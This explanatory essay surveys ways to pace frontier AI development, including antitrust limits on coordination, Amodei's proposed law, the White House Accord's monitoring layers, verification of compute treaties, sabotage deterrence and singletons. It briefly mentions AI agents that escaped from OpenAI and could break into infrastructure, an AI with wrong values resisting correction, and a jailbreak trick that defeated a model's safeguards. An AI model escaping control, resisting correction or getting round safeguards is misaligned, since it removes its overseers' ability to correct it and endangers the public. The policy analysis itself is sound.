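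The programmes at OpenAI are also designed to check safety, and none of the four tasks measures how fast the company is improving its models. METR estimated this for Anthropic in October, but there was no agreed limit to compare the estimate with. Evaluators could verify a pacing agreement only after the companies had decided what it required, and every party to it would need similar inspections. Other companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September 2026, promised to work with outside auditors or evaluators, but an audit doesn't require ongoing access.

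### Competition law

Governments normally want rivals to compete. A price war, for example, hurts the companies but helps their customers, and competition law exists partly to stop companies from agreeing to end one. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American competition law, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, which could include an agreement to improve AI models more slowly.

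Amodei raised this problem in his September essay. According to the Associated Press's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), he wanted the government to mediate between companies, or at least to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption or new legislation to begin.

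They may both be right, because they were partly discussing different things. A company can invite evaluators, publish its test results or slow down without any agreement with a rival. Companies can often cooperate on research and technical standards too. A joint limit on how fast they improve competing products is much riskier, since American courts are especially hostile to agreements that restrict output.

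A safety motive may not protect an agreement from antitrust law. In 1978 the US Supreme Court considered an engineering society's rule forbidding members to bid against one another on price. The engineers argued that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings, but the Court held that the Sherman Act doesn't allow competitors to justify restricting competition on the grounds that competition itself is dangerous. AI developers who agreed to slow down for safety would have to explain why their case was different.

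Four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX's AI business and Google on September 18, six days after the chief executives' public exchange. They want to represent paying subscribers across the country, and argue that a coordinated slowdown would make the subscriptions less valuable. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that they want a court order stopping the coordination, and triple damages.

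The complaint in *Buist v. Anthropic* relies on public statements and press reports. It treats Amodei's essay as an offer and his rivals' replies as acceptance, describing the deal as "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". It also cites Amodei's request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew they were taking a legal risk. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, had confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

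The plaintiffs still have to show that the companies made an agreement. The replies endorsed a general direction without setting a limit, and companies may lawfully reach similar decisions independently. Subscribers may also struggle to show that they lost anything, since AI progress hadn't noticeably slowed by November. The press had reported no ruling as of early December, which is normal so soon after a filing.

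Even if the suit fails, it may discourage companies from making the most useful kind of offer, such as a public promise to wait 60 days if two named rivals do the same. Clearer terms do more to reassure rivals, but they also make it easier for a plaintiff to prove an agreement.

Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the companies' request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse" and propose a way to structure safety talks until the federal government takes the lead. Suspicion is reasonable, because a slowdown could save the companies money and talks about safety could spread to prices or customers. Companies also don't need an exemption for most of the precautions they could take today, so lacking one is a poor excuse for not taking them. But a joint limit on the pace of development does carry legal risk, as the lawsuit shows. A waiver that covered only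 specified safety measures, and required a government official at the talks and a public record, would be harder to abuse than a general exemption.

An American waiver wouldn't protect the companies everywhere. Constantin notes that the European Union stopped granting individual exemptions in 2004. The EU's only similar guidance on standards agreed between competitors concerns sustainability.

Some politicians have asked the companies to coordinate anyway. On September 3, before Amodei's essay, five state legislators from New York, Illinois and California published *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026). They had sponsored what they called the three strongest state laws on frontier AI safety. The statement called on all frontier developers to immediately negotiate and establish a Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework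 that third parties could verify. The legislators didn't propose a speed limit or a penalty, and they didn't want the framework to replace legislation. They turned to the companies because they expected AI to advance faster than governments could act.

Their public appeal for such an agreement doesn't make it legal, because a state can shield private companies from federal antitrust law only if it adopts a clear policy of allowing the conduct and actively supervises it.

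## Laws, treaties and threats that change the incentives

A law binds even the companies that refuse to sign a pledge, and Congress can authorise cooperation that competition law would otherwise forbid. Countries have no legislature above them, so they have to rely on treaties, trade and threats.

### What a binding rule changes

A developer can have two reasons to race. It may gain something extra if the others pace, and it avoids falling behind if they race. In the table, the first is worth 20 and the second 30. The expected fine is the fine multiplied by the chance of getting caught.

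| | The others pace | The others race |
|---|---|---|
| **Pace** | 50 | 0 |
| **Race, no fine** | 70 | 30 |
| **Race, expected fine of 25** | 45 | 5 |
| **Race, expected fine of 35** | 35 | −5 |

With no fine, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. An expected fine of 25 turns it into a stag hunt, because a developer then does better to pace if the others pace, but still does better to race if they race. Each developer will therefore pace if it trusts the law to restrain the others. An expected fine above 30 makes pacing the better choice whatever the others do.

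A law that slows everyone down also binds developers that aren't in a trap. A developer that thinks the danger is small, and would rather race than have everyone slow down, is worse off under such a law. The argument for binding it anyway is that it might harm everyone else.

Fines work badly against a developer that expects its next system to give it lasting power, because no later penalty would matter to it. A government would have to stop the developer before it built the system.

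The US government has already held models back. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that Anthropic suspended two models for several weeks in mid-2026 to comply with export controls, and that officials made OpenAI delay the full rollout of one of its models. Because the administration did this with few published rules, companies can't plan around such decisions or count on them to restrain rivals.

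### Amodei's five principles

In June 2026, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compared frontier models to aircraft and proposed giving the government the power to block or reverse their release. By November he had gone further, outlining a law with five elements in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). The law would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. Parekh (2026) describes it in more detail in *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*.

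| Principle | What the law would require | What Anthropic already does |
|---|---|---|
| **Risk assessment** | Developers assess each frontier model when they start training it or using it internally, and disclose serious incidents | Publishes risk reports, with some redactions |
| **Testing and auditing** | An agency or licensed testers examine models, and the government can block a release or a training run | Lets outsiders test its models, but none of them can block one |
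| **Embedded evaluators** | Outsiders with employee-like access check that safety practices work as described | Has admitted a METR team |
| **A speed limit on self-improvement** | Developers wait before using a much stronger model to build the next one | Waits 14 days |
| **Pacing the frontier** | An agency blocks models that pass a capability threshold without matching safety and security | Has delayed one pretraining run and paused general releases of new frontier models |

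The waiting period slows development by less than its length, because researchers can keep using the older model in the meantime. Suppose the next model would take *N* days to develop with the old model's help, and the new model makes the work *m* times as fast. Without a rule, development takes *N*/*m* days. With a wait of *W* days, it takes *W* + (*N* − *W*)/*m*. The rule therefore costs

*W*(1 − 1/*m*)

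days per generation. If the new model doubles the speed of research, Amodei's suggested 60 to 90 days would delay each generation by 30 to 45 days, and Anthropic's 14 days would delay it by a week. If the new model makes research ten times as fast, the longer wait costs 54 to 81 days.

The rule therefore has the most effect when AI speeds up research the most. Amodei said a wait would stop AI "accelerating out of control", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). The rule's weak point is its trigger, because if only a significantly stronger model starts the wait, a developer could build several slightly stronger ones instead. Safety researchers can also use the new model during Anthropic's wait, and some safety work makes AI more capable.

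For the fifth principle, Amodei had considered limiting the computing power that companies use to make models more capable. He now prefers capability thresholds, since a company can move past a threshold by making its models safer. But an agency would have to set the thresholds using tests that developers themselves often find inconclusive.

None of this is law. Anthropic's own steps are voluntary, and Amodei calls them experiments, according to Parekh's *AI: Dario's ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (2026). Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027, and some senators are preparing comprehensive bills, but the president would normally have to sign a bill for it to become law.

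### The White House Accord

President Trump prefers companies to police themselves. On September 29, 2026, he and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's AI business signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is the administration's name for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists its four layers of control:

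- The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and afterwards.
- An internal team checks that this monitoring works.
- An outside auditor or evaluator checks it independently.
- An independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure that somebody fixes the problems.

The Accord had no dates until December 3, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. Stan (2026) gives the schedule in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

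| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form the internal team, hire the auditor, and announce a timetable for technical controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| January 31, 2027 | "Aim" to hold a meeting of the board committee |

All these commitments are voluntary. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Trump called the Accord morally binding, but it creates no legal duties, and the auditors have no deadline. The signatories accept that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

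The four layers don't limit how fast anyone develops AI. They are also fairly cheap, and a rival gains little when a company hires an auditor, so competition was never a good reason to refuse them. The Accord could still help with pacing later, because if all six companies have working auditors, a government that wanted to enforce a speed limit would have people in place who already know the companies' systems. But Microsoft, Amazon and the Chinese developers might also race, and they haven't signed it.

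### Regulatory capture

David Sacks's charge of regulatory capture in September has a long history. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries normally gain control of the rules meant to restrain them, because each company has a lot at stake in those rules while each member of the public has very little. Olson's farmers, if they manage to organise, lobby for a tariff for much the same reason.

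The charge is most convincing when it doesn't depend on anyone lying. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, grants that Amodei has a conscience and believes what he writes. But Amodei's September plan would require the whole industry to adopt practices that Anthropic already followed, when Anthropic was, in Karpf's view, winning the race. The plan would add little to Anthropic's costs and more to its rivals'.

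Karpf is especially doubtful about evaluators who work inside the company. He notes that Anthropic advertises junior jobs at around $400,000 a year. If the evaluators earn far less, he expects many of them to apply for those jobs, and if the industry pays them as well as its own staff, they will depend on it. He compares this to the accounting firm Arthur Andersen's audits of Enron, which failed to stop Enron's fraud. He argues that outside evaluators need legal authority, as bank supervisors do.

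Safety rules can also protect big companies from smaller competitors. Testing that costs $25 million would take 0.1% of a developer's $25 billion budget, but a quarter of a start-up's $100 million. According to Lawfare, several bills therefore exempt companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue, although start-ups dispute that this spares them the burden.

The best reply is to judge a proposal by what it would do, since a rule can benefit the company that asks for it and still be good. By that test, Amodei's November outline is better than his September plan. It would let the government stop Anthropic's own training runs and make outside evaluators a legal requirement, as Karpf says they must be. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, also quotes Amodei as saying that a federal law should be "a floor rather than a ceiling", so that states could go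 further, and that obeying it shouldn't protect a company from lawsuits. A company seeking protection would normally want the opposite on both points.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found that OpenAI's spring proposal specified how state laws would be overridden in much more detail than the tests, thresholds or assessors that the rest of the proposal depended on. A law written that way would remove existing state rules before the new ones worked.

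AI companies could still later capture the regulation that Amodei outlines. Its most important rule is a threshold that nobody has defined, and most of the experts on where to set it work for the companies or hope to. A company with strong safeguards would also like a threshold that its rivals can't meet. Congress could reduce this risk by funding the evaluators itself and limiting how soon they can take jobs in the industry. Refusing to regulate wouldn't avoid the problem, because the companies would then write all of their own rules.

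### How far a lead over China allows America to slow down

American law can't bind Chinese developers, and Amodei has argued that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China. Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (May 2026) argues that this lead matters partly because powerful AI might replace the people dictators have always needed to carry out surveillance and repression. Chinese developers also seem to take fewer precautions. Only 3 of the top 13 had published any safety evaluations as of 2025. In an American government test, a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common trick for getting past safeguards, compared with 8% for American models.

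Anthropic wants the United States to tighten its controls on chip exports and stop Chinese companies from training on the outputs of American models. It hopes these measures would secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. According to Parekh, Amodei puts the present lead at no more than 6 to 12 months.

Suppose America is nine months ahead and China keeps going at full speed. China would draw level if America stopped for nine months or went at half speed for eighteen. Either way, America would end up nine months behind where it would have been, so its lead allows nine months of delay in total. It would do best to save most of that delay for the point when its models are most dangerous, if it can recognise that point.

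This calculation assumes that China's speed doesn't depend on America's. Anthropic itself argues that Chinese companies have stayed close partly by copying American models. If a fraction *k* of China's progress depends on American progress, then a lead of *L* months buys

*L*/(1 − *k*)

months of delay. With *k* at one half, nine months become eighteen. The more China copies, the more slowly it advances when America slows down. Better security against copying would lengthen the lead but weaken this effect.

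Another objection is that a lead helps only if the leader eventually gives some of it up. A government that always wants to stay as far ahead as possible will never slow down, however large its lead. Anthropic argues that a close race would make companies and governments less willing to take precautions, and most of the one-shot race models support this, but even a comfortable lead doesn't guarantee caution.

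The plan may also make an agreement harder to reach. Anthropic expects talks with China to go best when America is far ahead, but China has as much reason to want to negotiate from the lead. Its leaders could see export controls as an attempt to keep their country permanently weaker, and might refuse a treaty that froze the gap. As Katzke and Futerman argued, a nuclear power that expects to lose its deterrent may attack before that happens. The export controls would have to come with a credible offer to relax them, and Anthropic doesn't propose one.

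The argument is strongest against a long American pause without an agreement, which would use up the whole lead, and much weaker against rules that cause a few weeks' delay.

The two governments took a first step during a state visit in September 2026, when the White House moved to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents and to encourage further cooperation. Amodei welcomed the move in a footnote. A hotline doesn't slow AI development, but it could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If agents like the ones that escaped from OpenAI broke into a Chinese power company, Beijing might mistake the break-in for an American attack, and a quick call could stop the nervousness that Schelling described from spreading.

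### What a treaty would have to check

The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that starting with domestic regulation may be good, although the group's plan for 2040 puts an international agreement first. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* is also more optimistic about domestic rules than about international agreements, but still fairly pessimistic about both. A country that has learned to inspect its own developers could offer the same inspections to a rival, but if it has to regulate first, it risks being the only one that does.

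The most detailed draft treaty comes from MIRI, where Yudkowsky works. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher et al., 2025) proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would ban training runs using more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and monitor those above 10²². People could keep using existing models. The proposal is much stricter than pacing, but a pacing treaty would need many of the same checks.

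**Chips.** Inspectors first have to know who owns the chips. Only a few companies design and make advanced AI chips, and only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the most advanced machines for printing them. The coalition could therefore count new chips as they leave the factory. Finding chips already sold would be harder, especially smuggled ones.

A large data centre uses as much electricity as a city, so satellites and power records can reveal it. Small ones are easier to hide. Under MIRI's draft, anyone with more computing power than sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips would have to keep it at a registered, monitored site.

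The number sixteen makes sense given the training limits. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and training typically uses perhaps 40% of that. Sixteen chips would take about 18 days to reach 10²² operations and five years to reach 10²⁴. But someone who secretly linked a hundred such groups could reach 10²⁴ in 18 days, so inspectors have to track individual chips as well as large buildings.

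**Training runs.** A registered data centre can serve customers or train a new model, and the two look similar from outside. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) describes a way to tell them apart. Each chip occasionally records a fingerprint of the model it is working on. The developer keeps a log of the training and later shows it to inspectors, who repeat a few randomly chosen steps and check that the results match the fingerprints. If the inspectors do this at a site they and the developer both trust, the developer needn't hand over its model.

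Inspectors can check a random sample of chips instead of every one. If 1% of chips violate the rules, a sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them. The sample can't include chips that the owner has kept off the register, so the chips have to be counted first.

Research into better methods lets developers do more with the same computing power. If efficiency triples every year, roughly the rate that the research group Epoch AI estimated before AI began to do much of the research, then after three years a legal run of 10²⁴ operations would achieve what once took 2.7 × 10²⁵, slightly more than Epoch's estimate for GPT-4. The coalition would have to keep lowering its limit or restrict the research. MIRI's draft restricts it, and relies on interviews, whistleblowers and spies to find violations. This restriction is probably the draft's weakest part, because a few people can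 work on an idea without a data centre. Many governments would also object to banning a field of science.

Inspectors have to find a violation before the violator benefits from it. If a secret project needs six months to produce a dangerous system, a check that takes three months leaves time to respond. As AI speeds up research, inspectors will have less time.

Scher and colleagues think their agreement would be technically sufficient if countries adopted it now, but that the political will doesn't yet exist. The technical problems are probably easier to solve than the political one, because a government that wanted a treaty could accept imperfect checks on chips and data centres. A government that expected to win the race would find fault with any inspection system.

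### How trade restrictions saved the ozone layer

Countries have occasionally written treaties that made it unattractive to stay out. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limited chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and spray cans that were destroying the ozone layer. A country that kept making CFCs would save money and still benefit from other countries' efforts to protect the ozone layer. To discourage this, members agreed to stop trading CFCs, and some products containing them, with countries outside the treaty.

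Scott Barrett argues in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003) that these restrictions gave the problem a tipping point. Suppose there are ten similar countries. Joining costs a country 2, and trade between a member and a non-member stops, which costs each of them 1. If *k* of the other nine have joined, a country that joins loses 2 + (9 − *k*), and one that stays out loses *k*. Joining is better only when *k* is at least 6, so once six countries have joined, the rest do too.

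The treaty's terms helped it get past that point. It took effect only after at least eleven countries, accounting for two thirds of the world's consumption, had ratified it. Richer countries also set up a fund to pay for the transition in poorer ones. Every member of the United Nations had joined by 2009.

The ozone problem was easier to solve than AI, however. *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (Sunstein, 2007) cites an American government estimate that the controls would cost the United States $21 billion and, even if no other country acted, bring it benefits of about $1.4 trillion, mostly by preventing skin cancer. The United States, the largest consumer, therefore had no temptation to defect. Chemical companies were also developing substitutes that they could sell at a profit, whereas an AI company has no substitute for the most capable model.

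Cheating on the CFC ban was also less dangerous than cheating on an AI agreement, where one undetected project might be enough for a disaster. In 2018, scientists found that somebody was releasing banned CFCs, and they later traced much of the gas to eastern China. Emissions fell again after the discovery, and the ozone layer kept recovering.

Trade in AI chips gives the United States and its allies more leverage than anyone had over CFCs, since China can't yet make enough advanced chips for itself. But Barrett's mechanism requires members to treat countries that join differently from those that don't. The United States already restricts its best chips, so China wouldn't lose much more by refusing a treaty. To use the mechanism, the United States would have to offer China chips in exchange for accepting inspections, whereas Anthropic's plan for a lasting lead involves withholding them. The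 mechanism might work sooner on other countries that hope to build large data centres, because they can still buy the chips and could lose that access by refusing to join.

### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that rivals can restrain each other without a treaty, through what they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. They reason that a country that saw a rival about to build a superintelligence would feel threatened whether or not the rival kept control of it, and would therefore sabotage the project. On this reasoning, if every government expected sabotage, none would try to build one.

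"Superintelligence Strategy" describes a ladder of increasingly drastic actions a government could take against a rival's AI project: spying, secretly corrupting a training run, openly attacking a data centre's power or cooling, and finally bombing it. The paper recommends that countries explain this ladder to one another and build data centres far from cities. It also argues that the mutual threat of sabotage already exists, since any large data centre is vulnerable.

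Suppose a country gets 50 if nobody builds a superintelligence, 80 if it alone builds one, and 20 if a rival sabotages its attempt. It will refrain from building if the chance of successful sabotage is above one half. The threat of sabotage must also be believable. If the rival gets 10 by letting the project finish, 40 by sabotaging it without starting a war, and −100 if the sabotage starts a war, it should attack only when the chance of war is below about 21%. A secret cyberattack might meet that condition, but bombing a data centre in a country with nuclear weapons probably wouldn't.

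The policy researcher Peter Wildeford has argued that the comparison with nuclear deterrence is poor. Everyone can see a nuclear explosion, but a country might not know how close its rival's AI is to the point that calls for an attack. Progress is gradual, so there is no obvious red line. Hendrycks and his colleague Adam Khoja replied that deterrence has often worked with vague red lines, and that companies with thousands of employees are bad at keeping secrets.

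Their reply may be right for a project in one huge building, but it is less convincing for one spread across many sites. Sabotage also only delays a project, because the victim can keep copies of the model elsewhere and start again. It would probably drive the work underground or to more secret sites, where spies and inspectors would see less of it. A government in a hurry might also harm ordinary companies by mistaking a data centre that serves customers for one that trains a dangerous model.

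The threat resembles a game of chicken as much as deterrence. Each government wants the other to believe that it will attack, and neither wants to back down first. But if both think an attack is likely, each has more reason to accept inspections. Deterrence is therefore more useful for supporting a treaty than for replacing one, and MIRI's draft treaty lets members take action against a country that refuses to stop.

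### A single authority

A singleton would end the competition between countries, which inspections and threats only manage. Nick Bostrom's essay *What is a Singleton?* (2006) defines a singleton as a world order with one decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and control the most important features of its territory. A singleton could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship or a superintelligent machine. Bostrom also includes a strong set of shared moral rules, provided that people could enforce them effectively.

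A singleton could stop an arms race the way a national government stops companies from dumping waste. No rival could undercut it, so it could keep art, leisure or an unspoiled forest even if these brought no competitive advantage. This is why Alexander hopes for a singleton with human values.

But whoever controls a singleton faces no competition either. People who dislike their government can now move abroad, ask another country for help, or at least see that others live differently. In *The Totalitarian Threat*, the economist Bryan Caplan (2008) argues that comparisons with other countries helped weaken past dictatorships, and that a totalitarian world government could last far longer because its people would have no other country to compare it with. He guessed there was a 5% chance that such a government would emerge within a thousand years and then last at least another thousand.

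AI makes the danger more immediate, because a small group could seize power and keep it without much support if machines did the work of soldiers and officials. The first developer of a superintelligence might be able to do this, so racing to create a good singleton could also produce a bad one.

Good intentions wouldn't remove the risk of a mistake. Suppose each government has a 10% chance of permanently adopting some terrible policy. Among ten independent governments, there is a 65% chance that at least one will adopt such a policy, but only one chance in ten billion that all of them will. Under a single government, there is a 10% chance that everyone has to live with it. Creating an AI with slightly wrong values would be a mistake of this kind, and the AI might resist correction.

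These dangers depend on how much the authority controls. A body that only inspected large data centres and stopped dangerous training runs would leave countries free to differ about everything else. But it would need enough force to act against a superpower, and it might use that force for other purposes. Members could require several rival governments to approve any attack, or let the body's powers expire unless members voted to renew them. But either safeguard would make it easier for one government to block action against itself.
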